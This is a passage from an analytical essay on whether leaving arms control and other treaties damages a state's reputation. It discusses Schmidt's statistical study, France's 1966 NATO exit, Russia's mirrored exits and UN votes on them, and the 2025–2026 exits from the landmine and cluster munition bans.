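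The comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences, which he illustrates with seven imaginary states. Before the exit, the average remaining member joins 1.5 treaties with the departing state, and the average outsider joins 1. Afterwards both averages are 0.5. The estimated effect is:

(0.5 − 1.5) − (0.5 − 1) = −0.5

Members cut back by one treaty on average, but outsiders also cut back by half a treaty, presumably for reasons that affected everyone. Only the remaining half treaty counts as an effect of the exit. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had left. In the real data, the two groups did move in parallel before the exit.

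Schmidt's main estimate, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, is that remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties alongside the departing state over the seven years after it announced its exit. The reduction was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and reached 9.8 per cent after four years.

The average treaty in the study has about 25 members, each of which joined 2.1 treaties with the departing state in the year before the exit. At that rate, the members would deposit about 368 ratifications over seven years (25 × 2.1 × 7). A 7.9 per cent reduction removes 29 of them, or about one per member, and leaves 339. A state with many partners might notice the total, but its relationship with any one of them changes little.

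States outside the treaty did not significantly change their behaviour, although they could all see the exit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a state has a single general reputation. Schmidt also tested the byproduct argument by treating each exit as if it had happened up to five years earlier, and found no consistent sign that members had begun to cut back before the actual exit.

The figure of 7.9 per cent is less precise than it looks, because the size of the reduction depends heavily on the method. When he used a standard regression without matching, the estimated reduction was only 2.0 to 3.4 per cent. He has a good reason to prefer the larger figure, since that kind of regression can be biased when many exits happen at different times. The effect is also weaker when he includes all 572 exits.

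Ratification is a fairly indirect measure of trust. A government decides whether to join a treaty with fifty members for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with any one member. It might also sign a treaty with a state it distrusts but insist on stricter inspections, and the count of ratifications would not show that distrust. Governments can also express blame in other ways, such as votes at the United Nations.

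Departing states themselves also join fewer treaties after an exit, both with members of the treaty they left and with non-members. Schmidt's estimate excludes this decline because it measures only other states' behavior. Someone who counted a state's new treaties before and after an exit could easily mistake its own loss of interest for a penalty imposed by others.

### Which exits did the most damage

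Members reacted more strongly when the state that left was a major power. Schmidt thinks this is because these exits attract more attention, and he concludes that power does not protect a state from the consequences.

That conclusion fits the general finding less neatly than he suggests. When a major power left, outsiders also seemed to reduce their cooperation slightly, as we would expect if leaving damaged its general reputation. In one of his checks, members also reduced cooperation before a major power left, though the other checks did not show this. Major powers may therefore lose more cooperation by leaving, but it is less clear that they lose it only from other members.

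Exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no statistically significant effect, while exits from larger ones generally did. This counts against the idea that outsiders fail to react only because they have not heard about the exit. If that were so, the gap between members' and outsiders' reactions should have been widest for small treaties, because exits from them are the easiest to overlook.

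The study also tests whether damage spreads from one subject to another. Schmidt groups economic treaties with security treaties, because leaving one directly harms the other members, and human rights treaties with environmental treaties, because the harm is more diffuse. Exits in either group reduced later cooperation within that group. Exits from economic or security treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment.

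This is evidence against at least the strong form of Downs and Jones's view, in which a state's reputation on one subject doesn't affect its reputation on others. But many treaties cover more than one subject, and the effect across subjects was weaker when he left those out.

### Whether the study covers arms control treaties

Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The group with direct costs contains 129 exits, so at least 120 of those were from treaties that did not deal with security. The results for this group mostly describe what happens when states leave trade, shipping and commodity agreements.

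Almost none of the exits from the five treaties can be in the sample. The study excludes bilateral treaties, which rules out the ABM and INF treaties. Its data end in 2010, before the United States left Open Skies and Russia withdrew from the CFE Treaty.

North Korea's exit from the NPT falls within the years Schmidt covers but is probably missing from his data too. According to Schmidt, only two of the 222 exits broke their treaty's notice rules. Those were Britain's departure from a European agreement on visas for refugees and China's from the International Rice Commission. North Korea claimed to be free of the NPT after one day instead of the required three months, so its exit would have been a third if he had included it.

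The most plausible candidate is Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty in December 2007, because he counts suspensions in the register as withdrawals. Even if it is one of the nine, the data cover only the three years after it.

He thinks his theory could apply to bilateral treaties, but he leaves them out because the records often don't show which side ended the treaty. If two countries later sign fewer agreements, it is also hard to tell which of them became reluctant. Omitting bilateral treaties leaves a serious gap for arms control, where the most important treaties have often been between Washington and Moscow.

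If his findings do carry over, the American exit from Open Skies should have damaged the country's reputation more than most withdrawals do, since a major power left a security treaty with more than thirty members. But most of those members were American allies who depended on the United States for their defence, so they had strong reasons to keep cooperating whatever they thought of the decision.

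### France's exit in 1966

Because the study has so few security cases, Schmidt examines one closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France was leaving NATO's military structure and that allied forces had to leave France. France stayed in the alliance itself. Schmidt treats the withdrawal as an exit from the alliance's status of forces agreement, which governs the legal position of allied troops.

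France's departure was expensive for the other allies. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels, and the American defence secretary estimated the cost of leaving France at $175 million to $275 million.

France's withdrawal was also expected. De Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would leave NATO if he governed France, and the other members began preparing in the summer of 1965. If the byproduct argument were right, their cooperation with France should have fallen before the announcement. Instead, NATO members' ratifications of treaties alongside France followed the same trend as other states' ratifications until 1966, then fell below them for several years.

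President Johnson tried to prevent retaliation. Before the formal announcement, the State Department told its missions to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation". American officials were still angry. When de Gaulle told the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops must leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead Americans in its military cemeteries.

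The anger led American and West German officials to demand more from France in return for letting its troops stay in Germany, including rights for allies to cross French territory and airspace. Other governments saw an opportunity. Britain revived its attempt to join the European Economic Community, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would gladly sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Evidently, a state's poor reputation among its former partners may not deter their rivals from dealing with it.

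The penalty did not last. NATO members' cooperation with France began to recover around the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and was back to its earlier level by 1972. Many officials had believed they could wait for de Gaulle to go and that France would then return.

This suggests that governments blamed the leader more than the country, so a change of government soon after an exit might reduce the damage. Across all of Schmidt's cases, however, the effect of withdrawal was much the same whether or not the departing state changed leaders in the following six years. He therefore thinks France may be an exception, perhaps because few leaders are as closely identified with a policy as de Gaulle was.

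### States that leave international organizations

Research on international organizations finds a similar pattern. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) treats membership as a way for governments to make their promises believable. If a government leaves an organization, investors and other states may trust its remaining promises less.

They find that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence, although the damage varies with the earlier reputations of the state and the organization. Withdrawal also lowers a state's chance of winning an elected seat on the UN Security Council and makes other states less likely to sign treaties with it later.

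Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the material losses from leaving economic organizations, which make up more than half of the total, are small on average. They had expected this because states tend to leave when they can bear the losses, can find substitutes for what they give up, and sometimes gain from going. States probably leave arms treaties under similarly favorable conditions. The United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia was weak and seemed unlikely to retaliate, so its experience may be a poor guide to what happens to a state that leaves at a bad moment.

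The finding about investors is hard to reconcile with the idea that only former partners react, since investors are not parties to treaties. One explanation is that investors care about how predictable a government is and can change their minds within days, while a foreign ministry rarely reviews its whole treaty policy because another state has left a treaty.

Another explanation is that investors are reacting to the conditions that lead a state to withdraw rather than to the withdrawal itself. A later policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), reports that states are more likely to leave when their power is declining and their policies have moved away from those of other members. Analysts might rate such a state lower even if it stayed.

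These penalties would barely have affected the three states that left the five treaties. The United States and Russia hold permanent seats on the Security Council, so they never stand for election to it. North Korea had few foreign investors and was an unlikely candidate for a seat.

Leaving an organization is also often temporary. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find that about half the departing states later returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan and came back in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and has announced a third departure for the end of 2026. Helfer describes how Iceland left the international whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body and rejoined ten years later.

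If exits ruined a state's reputation, organizations would probably be slower to take their former members back. But organizations may take them back because they need the money, and UNESCO gained a large contributor each time the United States returned. None of the three states has returned to any of the five arms treaties. Destroyed missiles and retired observation aircraft are harder to restore than dues payments, and two of the treaties no longer exist.

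### What surveys say about trust

Survey experiments can show what people believe about a state, which statistics on treaties cannot. In these experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare their answers.

One such experiment, in October and November 2016, tested how far distrust spreads from one subject to another. The researcher surveyed 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans about an imaginary security treaty in which South Korea had promised the United States not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some participants read that South Korea had kept the promise, and others read that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. The researcher then asked about a new agreement to protect historical monuments in wartime.

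Americans who read about the torture were 23.3 percentage points less confident that South Korea would keep the new agreement. Among South Koreans, the story lowered their estimate of Americans' trust by 12.6 points. It would be unwise to compare these numbers directly, because the surveys differed in translation and other ways.

Everyone in the second part of the experiment read about the torture, but the subject of the new agreement varied. The Americans were least confident about another agreement on prisoners. Their confidence was 4.7 points higher for an agreement on monuments, and another 10.0 points higher than that for one on tariffs. They were less distrustful when the new agreement was less closely related to the original offence, much as Downs and Jones would expect.

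South Koreans did not foresee this. They expected Americans to trust them 5.9 points more over monuments than over prisoners, but the trust they expected over monuments and over tariffs did not differ significantly. People may therefore overestimate how widely their own country's bad behaviour will damage its reputation. If officials make the same mistake, fear for its reputation could keep a state in a treaty even when leaving would do only narrow damage.

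The experiment has limits. Americans may expect any country to keep a tariff agreement more readily than one about prisoners, although their written reasons suggest that they treated the subjects as separate. The American sample also came from an online marketplace for paid tasks and was more liberal than the country as a whole. Most importantly, the story described a secret violation, which ought to do more damage than an announced, lawful exit. The 23.3-point loss is therefore best read as a rough upper bound on how much a withdrawal might reduce public trust.

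Research on American reliability has mostly concerned domestic politics. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) reports an experiment in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Britain on confidence in American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Whether Democrats or Republicans were in charge made little difference to people's confidence, but signs of political division, such as polarisation and a Congress controlled by the president's opponents, lowered it.

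They also describe earlier work by Rachel Myrick, who found that high polarisation made the British public less likely to see the United States as a reliable future partner. Neither experiment asked about treaty withdrawal, but the results are relevant because American treaty exits have sharply divided the parties. According to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, an article on a Tufts University website, 73 per cent of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty and 74 per cent of Democrats opposed it.

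Such a split could help or harm the country's reputation. Foreign governments can blame one president, as NATO members blamed de Gaulle, and wait for the next. Or they can conclude that any treaty with the United States may last only until the other party wins an election. The survey results suggest the second response is more likely, since division lowered confidence whichever party held power.

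An American exit may harm the agreement less than it harms the United States. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, reports that public support around the world for such agreements stays largely intact after the United States leaves, and that an announcement of withdrawal mainly influences the president's own supporters. This finding doesn't show that the United States escaped blame, because people abroad can still value a treaty while thinking less of the country that left it.

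### The agreements each state made afterwards

A more direct test is whether the three states could still find partners for security agreements in the ten years after leaving. The table gives the clearest examples from the events described so far, but it is not a full count, and ten years have not yet passed for the exits since 2019.

| Exit | Later security agreements | Had the exit left the partner behind in the treaty? |
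|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty (notice in 2001) | Moscow Treaty with Russia, 2002; New START with Russia, 2010 | Yes |
| North Korea, NPT (2003) | Six-party joint statement, 2005; six-party deal that brought inspectors back, 2007 | Yes, all five partners |
| Russia, CFE suspension (2007) | New START with the United States, 2010 | Yes |
| United States, INF Treaty (2019) | Five-year extension of New START with Russia, 2021 | Yes |
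| United States, Open Skies (2020) | Agreement to station missiles in Germany, 2024, later dropped; agreement to sell Germany Tomahawks, 2026 | Yes |
| Russia, CFE withdrawal (2023) | Strategic partnership treaty with North Korea, 2024 | No. North Korea was never a party |

The United States and Russia, the two states most affected by the American exit from the ABM Treaty, were still able to agree on limits for their nuclear weapons. They signed the Moscow Treaty five months after the American notice, though talks already under way may have contributed to it. New START is better evidence, because Russia had had eight years to judge the American decision by the time it signed. The United States signed New START less than three years after Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, while Russia was still refusing CFE inspections.

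Either exit may still have done harm. Russia might have accepted deeper cuts, or signed sooner, if the ABM Treaty had survived, and nobody can list the agreements that governments quietly decided not to attempt. The record since 2019 is also much thinner, and the United States and Russia did not agree on a replacement for New START. Distrust over earlier exits may have contributed, but the war in Ukraine and the American demand to include China are more obvious reasons.

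Germany's behaviour suggests that allies can resent an exit and still cooperate. Germany criticised the American plan to leave the INF Treaty but later agreed to host American missiles and then to buy them. The more recent damage to America's reputation for reliability in Germany came from the cancelled deployment of 2026, which was not a treaty exit.

North Korea's two agreements, both of which had broken down by 2009, are weaker evidence of trust. The other five governments in the six-party talks negotiated with it because they wanted to stop its nuclear programme, not because they trusted it to keep its promises. A state with something dangerous to give up can find negotiating partners however bad its reputation is, but it may have to offer more before they believe it.

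North Korea and Russia, which had each left a major arms treaty, signed a treaty with each other in 2024. Russia had earlier voted to sanction North Korea, but by 2024 its own need for weapons and soldiers mattered more.

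## Russia's practice of matching American exits, and whether it shifts blame

A state that leaves a treaty probably damages its reputation less if other governments blame someone else for the treaty's collapse. Russia has presented several of its exits as responses to American ones, and it has twice asked the UN General Assembly to take its side. Excluding abstentions, most of the governments that voted supported Russia over the ABM Treaty, which it wanted to keep unchanged, but not over the INF Treaty, which NATO said Russia had broken.

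### The steps of a mirrored exit

In a mirrored exit, a state presents its departure as a like-for-like answer to another state's earlier exit or failure to ratify. Russia's version usually has four steps:

1. It lets the United States leave first, or points to a treaty the United States never ratified.
2. It promises not to do something, such as deploying a missile, as long as the United States doesn't do it either.
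3. It names an American act as the reason it can no longer hold back.
4. It leaves the treaty or lifts the restraint.

The order varies, and Russia sometimes skips a step. When it renounced START II in June 2002, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect, it made no conditional promise.

| Agreement | American act that Russia cited | Russia's step | Time between them | Did Russia answer like with like? |
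|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Suspension and notice of withdrawal | Suspension, February 2019 | Same day | Yes, in form |
| Missile moratorium | Typhon deployments from 2024 | End of the moratorium, August 2025 | Over a year | Only partly |
| Open Skies | Withdrawal, November 2020 | Withdrawal, December 2021 | Thirteen months | Yes, in form |
| Nuclear test ban | Failure to ratify | Withdrawal of ratification, 2023 | More than two decades | Yes |
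| Plutonium disposal | Sanctions, forces in eastern Europe and a new disposal method | Suspension, October 2016 | No single date | No |

A state that follows another out of a treaty loses least when the treaty has only two parties. Once the United States gave notice under the INF Treaty, the treaty was going to end in six months whatever Russia did, so Russia gave up very little by following. Open Skies had more than thirty other members, and Russia's departure ended their flights over Russia even though they had stayed in the treaty.

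### The INF Treaty and the missile moratorium

The Kremlin's *Meeting with Sergei Lavrov and Sergei Shoigu* (2019) records the meeting at which President Putin announced Russia's suspension of the INF Treaty. Lavrov, the foreign minister, accused the United States of violating the treaty since 1999, first with armed drones that resembled banned cruise missiles. Shoigu, the defence minister, then proposed two new weapons, a land-based version of the Kalibr naval cruise missile and a hypersonic missile. Putin replied, "Our response will be symmetrical," and approved both.

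Putin also said that the new weapons must not increase the defence budget, and that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. He told his ministers to stop proposing talks and wait until the United States was ready for an equal dialogue.

Russia repeated the promise when the treaty ended in August 2019. Exchange Monitor, an American trade publication, quoted it as saying that it would not deploy the missiles, "should we acquire any", where the United States did not. The wording implied that Russia had none, which NATO disputed. The Warsaw Institute's *INF Treaty Collapse Is Russia's Fault* (2019) reported that Russia had already deployed at least four battalions of the 9M729 missile. If so, Russia was asking NATO to accept a freeze after deploying its own missiles.

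Liang (2025) says in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that the United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately for this reason. Putin improved it in October 2020 by suggesting that NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and that Russia could check the American missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland. This would have addressed part of NATO's concern, but inspectors in Kaliningrad could not have found missiles based elsewhere in Russia.

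In December 2021 Russia proposed a new rule barring each country from placing the missiles within range of the other's territory. The United States said the next month that it was willing to discuss limits, but it left the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the foreign ministry said that its warnings had been ignored and that the situation was moving towards deployment of American-made missiles in Europe and Asia. The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025) adds that the ministry complained that it had asked NATO countries for a matching moratorium. The ministry cited Typhon launchers in the Philippines and at exercises in Australia, as Liang reports, and a container launcher that the US Navy took to the Danish island of Bornholm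 in 2023.

The ministry had a good case in Asia, where Typhon had been in the Philippines for more than a year. Its case in Europe was much weaker. The launcher on Bornholm was there for an exercise, and the United States had not yet test-fired a Tomahawk from that type of launcher. The planned deployment to Germany had not begun. Putin's promise applied region by region, so American missiles in Asia freed Russia to deploy its own only in Asia. Russia instead lifted the moratorium everywhere and then stationed its Oreshnik missile in Belarus. Putin had announced on 1 August, three days before the moratorium ended, that Oreshnik was already in serial production.

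### Open Skies, the test ban and plutonium

Russia left the Open Skies Treaty only after European governments refused its demand that they not pass images to Washington. The United States had already left the treaty, so only third countries could meet that demand.

The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, has never taken effect, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Lavrov complained at the 2019 meeting that Washington had "lost all interest" in joining. In 2023 Russia withdrew its own ratification and said it was restoring equality with the United States. Both countries remain signatories, and Russia says it will not test unless the United States tests first.

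Russia's 2023 withdrawal of its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is its most exact match in form, but the American failure to ratify doesn't explain the timing well. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 and Russia ratified it in 2000, so Russia joined knowing that the United States might stay out. Something else must have changed by 2023, most likely the war in Ukraine, which gave Russia a reason to put nuclear pressure on Western governments.

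Russia also gave up a diplomatic advantage. For more than twenty years it could say that it had ratified the test ban treaty and the United States had not. In November 2001 the General Assembly voted 161 to 1 to take note of a conference on bringing the treaty into force, and the United Nations record shows that the United States cast the only vote against.

The plutonium agreement of 2000 required Russia and the United States each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium. Putin suspended it in October 2016, while the United States was still a party. Russia had a relevant complaint, because the United States wanted to dilute and bury its plutonium instead of using it up in reactors as agreed. But Russia also demanded that the United States end its sanctions and reduce its forces in eastern Europe before Russia would resume the agreement. Neither demand concerned plutonium, so the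 suspension was closer to retaliation over the wider relationship than to reciprocity.

### Where Russia moved first

Two of Russia's most important exits did not follow an American one. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, it blamed NATO members for not ratifying the adapted version, but they were still carrying out the original treaty. When it suspended New START in 2023, the United States was still offering inspections and data.

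In Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, nevertheless blamed New START's lapse on Washington's position. But the treaty allowed no further extension. Russia has a fair but smaller complaint, that the United States did not take up Putin's offer to keep to the limits informally.

The INF case fits this pattern only if the first mover is the state that left first. By the American account, Russia had been violating the treaty for years before the United States gave notice of withdrawal, so Russia's symmetrical response matched an exit that its own violation had prompted.

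### Votes on the ABM and INF treaties

Russia took both the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty to the General Assembly while the United States was still a party. In 1999 it sponsored a resolution with China and Belarus calling for strict compliance with the ABM Treaty. According to the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, the aim was to rally support against American attempts to modify the treaty. The Assembly adopted similar resolutions in the next two years. Russia tried the same approach with the INF Treaty in 2018, after President Trump said he would end it.

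| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour, leaving out abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM, December 1999 | 80 | 4 | 68 | 95% |
| ABM, November 2000 | 88 | 5 | 66 | 95% |
| ABM, November 2001 | 82 | 5 | 62 | 94% |
| INF, October 2018 (whether to consider a text) | 31 | 55 | 54 | 36% |
| INF, December 2018 | 43 | 46 | 78 | 48% |

The American position on the ABM Treaty had little support. Only Albania, Israel and Micronesia joined the United States in voting against the resolution in 1999 (United Nations, 1999). Benin appeared to join them in 2001, but its representative said afterwards that he had meant to vote in favour.

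Ivanov, the former Russian foreign minister, later wrote that an overwhelming majority of countries had supported Russia in these votes. That is an exaggeration, since even in 2000 the 88 votes in favour came from fewer than half of the UN's 189 members. The country-by-country record in the UN General Assembly's *Preservation of an compliance with the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic* (2000) shows that France was the only NATO member to vote for the resolution. Seventeen others abstained, neither defending the American plan to change the treaty nor condemning it.

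Russia did much worse over the INF Treaty. In October 2018 the Assembly's disarmament committee refused to take up Russia's text, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Fails In Bid To Schedule UN Vote On Nuclear Treaty* (2018). Russia brought a resolution to the full Assembly in December and lost again. The United States had asked the Assembly to require a two-thirds majority and nobody objected, so Russia needed 60 of the 89 votes cast for or against.

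Some governments had turned against Russia since 2000. Ukraine and France had voted for the ABM resolution, but Ukraine voted against the INF one, as did the European Union's members, including France, according to TASS. Canada and New Zealand, which had abstained on the ABM resolution, also voted against the INF one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*, Canada said Russia was breaking the treaty, and New Zealand said the text sidestepped the issues that mattered most for the treaty's future.

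The alleged violation was probably the main reason for the change, but not the only one. Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and Canada cited Russia's aggression towards its neighbours as well as the 9M729 missile. Ukraine was very unlikely to vote for a Russian resolution in 2018, whatever the missile's range.

Russia had more success in creating doubt. Almost half the countries taking part in the December vote abstained, and many avoided saying who was at fault. Argentina and Peru called the treaty a matter for its two parties. Both had also abstained on the ABM Treaty in 2000, so this seems to be a habit rather than a judgment on the INF dispute. The Philippines broadly agreed with Russia's resolution but thought distrust overshadowed it. Malaysia said it could not decide whether Russia had broken the treaty. China, Iran, Pakistan and Viet Nam supported the resolution, and China said it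 opposed any unilateral withdrawal.

After Russia lost the vote, its foreign ministry accused the countries that had voted against it of "connivance or thoughtless over-compromising" that let Washington ruin the treaty, according to TASS.

The votes cannot show whether Russia shifts blame by matching an American exit, because they all took place before the United States gave notice and Russia followed. They show how much support Russia had built beforehand. Winning them also achieved little. Lavrov acknowledged in 2019 that the ABM resolutions had not stopped the United States from leaving.

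### Allied governments and public opinion

The United States also sought support for its exit. Trump's October 2018 announcement surprised his allies, and the German research foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that German and French leaders tried to mediate. On 4 December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, according to the Arms Control Association (2019). NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) records that the allies endorsed the finding that Russia was in material breach the same day.

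By August 2019 the allies had gone further. NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) said that "Russia bears sole responsibility for the demise of the Treaty." Russia's matching suspension had clearly not led the allies to put any blame on Washington in public. The statement may hide some disagreement, because NATO adopts its positions by consensus. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung considered a Russian violation highly likely but called it only the trigger for the collapse, and noted that the United States had made no serious effort to save the treaty.

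Opinion surveys mostly asked whether the United States should leave, not who was to blame. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed Americans in January 2019 after giving them a short briefing and the best arguments on both sides. Two-thirds opposed withdrawal, including 55 per cent of Republicans, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Overwhelming majority believe U.S. should remain in controversial arms accord*.

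A month later the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, found the partisan split described earlier, with nearly three-quarters of Republicans in favour of leaving. Its pollster, Smeltz, suggests in *Scholars vs the Public* that they were backing a Republican president, since 90 per cent of them also wanted an agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons. The briefing may explain much of the difference between the two surveys. Among international relations scholars, 90 per cent of liberals, 82 per cent of moderates and 51 per cent of conservatives opposed the withdrawal.

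Americans divided in a similar way over Open Skies. In July 2020 researchers at Western Kentucky University gave 1,026 people different combinations of arguments for and against leaving. Averaged across the groups, 67.7 per cent of Republicans supported the exit and 74.5 per cent of Democrats opposed it, according to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*. Many Americans therefore disapproved of their country's exits before Russia copied them, so Russia's response cannot be the reason.

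Russia's explanation did not reach most Russians in the plutonium case. When a Russian polling organisation asked people in October 2016 why the agreement had been suspended, TASS reported that 59 per cent could not say. Only 29 per cent connected the suspension with American actions. A technical agreement is easy to ignore, but Russians heard their government's account constantly.

### Fair answer or cover

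Russia's practice has a reasonable defence. No government can be expected to keep limits that its rival has abandoned, and a state that always stayed in a treaty after its rival left would reward the rival for leaving. Russia also waited a year before leaving Open Skies, and in 2020 it offered inspections that partly addressed NATO's concerns. The United States was willing to talk in January 2022, which suggests that officials in Washington did not think every Russian offer was empty.

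The other reading is that Russia wanted to be free of these agreements anyway and waited for an American act to justify leaving. The best evidence is the 9M729 missile, which Russia began developing more than a decade before the United States left the INF Treaty. The test ban also supports this reading, since Russia acted on a grievance it already had when it ratified the treaty.

Neither reading has to fit every case. Reciprocity explains Russia's suspension of the INF Treaty fairly well, because by February 2019 Russia could not have saved the treaty on its own. It is a much weaker explanation for why Russia had built the missile that gave the United States its reason to leave.

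Russian planning documents would settle the matter, but they are secret. The next best evidence is whether Russia ever held back a missile that was ready and that its army wanted, since a promise not to deploy means more in that case. Oreshnik could have provided such a test, but Russia lifted the moratorium within days of announcing serial production, so it spent hardly any time holding back missiles it had in quantity.

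Another way to test Russia's claim that it only responds to American acts is to see what it does when one of those acts is reversed. After the United States shelved its deployment in Germany, Putin's original formula required Russia to keep its own missiles out of Europe, at least until Germany receives its Tomahawks, but Russia has left Oreshnik in Belarus. Russian officials could reply that Germany has already agreed to buy the missiles and that NATO never accepted the formula. Russia's claim would be much easier to believe if it offered to remove Oreshnik in return for Germany cancelling the purchase, and let inspectors verify the removal.

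## Why strong and weak states pay different prices

Russia can veto UN Security Council resolutions, so it could leave treaties knowing that the Council would never sanction it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland are smaller states without a veto, but they have faced no known material penalty for leaving the international ban on landmines in 2025 and 2026. The governments best placed to punish them are their NATO allies.

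### What makes leaving cheap

Four advantages can lower the price of leaving a treaty:

- A permanent seat on the Security Council lets a state veto UN sanctions. Other governments can still act on their own, as Western ones did when Russia annexed Crimea.
- If other countries need a state's market, they hurt themselves by cutting off trade with it.
- Allies who depend on the departing state for their defence have a strong reason to keep cooperating with it, as America's European allies did after it left the INF and Open Skies treaties.
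- A protector can block or soften punishment for a weaker state. China did this for North Korea in 2003, but stopped after the nuclear test of 2006.

All four discourage other governments from punishing the state, mostly by making punishment more damaging to those who impose it. Even when governments could bear the damage, each would rather leave the punishment to the others. Schmidt calls this problem the "sanctioners' dilemma", a term borrowed from the political scientist Alexander Thompson.

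Suppose ten members of a treaty would each gain $20 million a year if sanctions brought back a state that had left. Cutting trade with a small economy costs each member $5 million a year, so all ten are better off if they impose sanctions together, although each would do even better if the other nine did so without it. Cutting trade with a large economy costs each member $50 million a year, so none has a reason to act even if the sanctions were certain to work.

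Schmidt expects the problem to be milder when an exit directly harms the remaining members, because each then has its own reason to retaliate.

### Six exits from two weapons bans

The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its members to make, keep or use anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Members can leave either treaty on six months' notice, and Lithuania has left both. The dates below come from Human Rights Watch (2025) and two charities that work on mines, MAG and Humanity & Inclusion.

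| Treaty | State | Notice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Lithuania | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Landmines | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Landmines | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Landmines | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments cited Russia, which belongs to neither treaty. Opanasenko's *Lithuania withdraws from the Convention on the Prohibition of Cluster Munitions* (2025) reports that Lithuania said Russia was using cluster munitions heavily and Lithuania needed every available weapon to deter an attack. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the landmine ban because military threats had "significantly increased". TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* quotes the speaker of Lithuania's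 parliament, who complained that the enemy "is not bound by any conventions".

They also had a legal reason to hurry. If a state is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends, the Ottawa Convention keeps it bound until the conflict ends. ICDS (2026), a brief from an Estonian defence think tank, concludes that the five left while they still lawfully could. Ukraine, already at war with Russia, could no longer leave before the war ended. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

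### Regret without penalties

Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least 47 countries that condemned Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions treaty. Treaty members had urged Lithuania to reconsider as soon as it gave notice. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), no state had left a global humanitarian treaty before.

The landmine exits seem to have met a milder response, even though five states were leaving this time. Human Rights Watch counted at least 22 members that expressed deep concern. The final report of the members' annual meeting in December 2025 expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this wording was too weak.

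The two counts are not strictly comparable, because Human Rights Watch published the first a year after Lithuania's notice and the second within six months of the landmine notices. But they fit the idea that states face milder consequences when they leave in a group or after another state has left. Some governments also accepted part of the security argument. Canada, which hosted the signing of the landmine ban and now leads NATO's force in Latvia, said it regretted the exits but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

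Abramson's account of the meeting mentions no sanctions or loss of aid. Campaigners have asked for stronger measures. WeMove Europe's petition *Protect civilians* (2026) calls on the European Union to ensure that none of its money, including its SAFE defence loans, pays for anti-personnel mines. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines asked UN officials and foreign ministers to press Poland and Finland to drop their plans to make mines. These requests suggest that governments had not already been applying much pressure.

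The largest expense for the departing states is buying mines, which leaving the treaty allowed but did not require. Perttula reports that Finland expects to spend about €100 million on a million mines, with production starting in 2028. According to the campaign, Poland plans to acquire 14.7 million, which would cost nearly €1.5 billion at the Finnish price. Estonia, by contrast, said in March 2025 that it had no plans to use such mines.

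Critics also predicted harm to the five states' reputations. The European Leadership Network's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* warned of damage extending "far beyond their borders". These predictions cannot be tested yet, because any fall in later cooperation would take years to show up in treaty records.

### Size or protection

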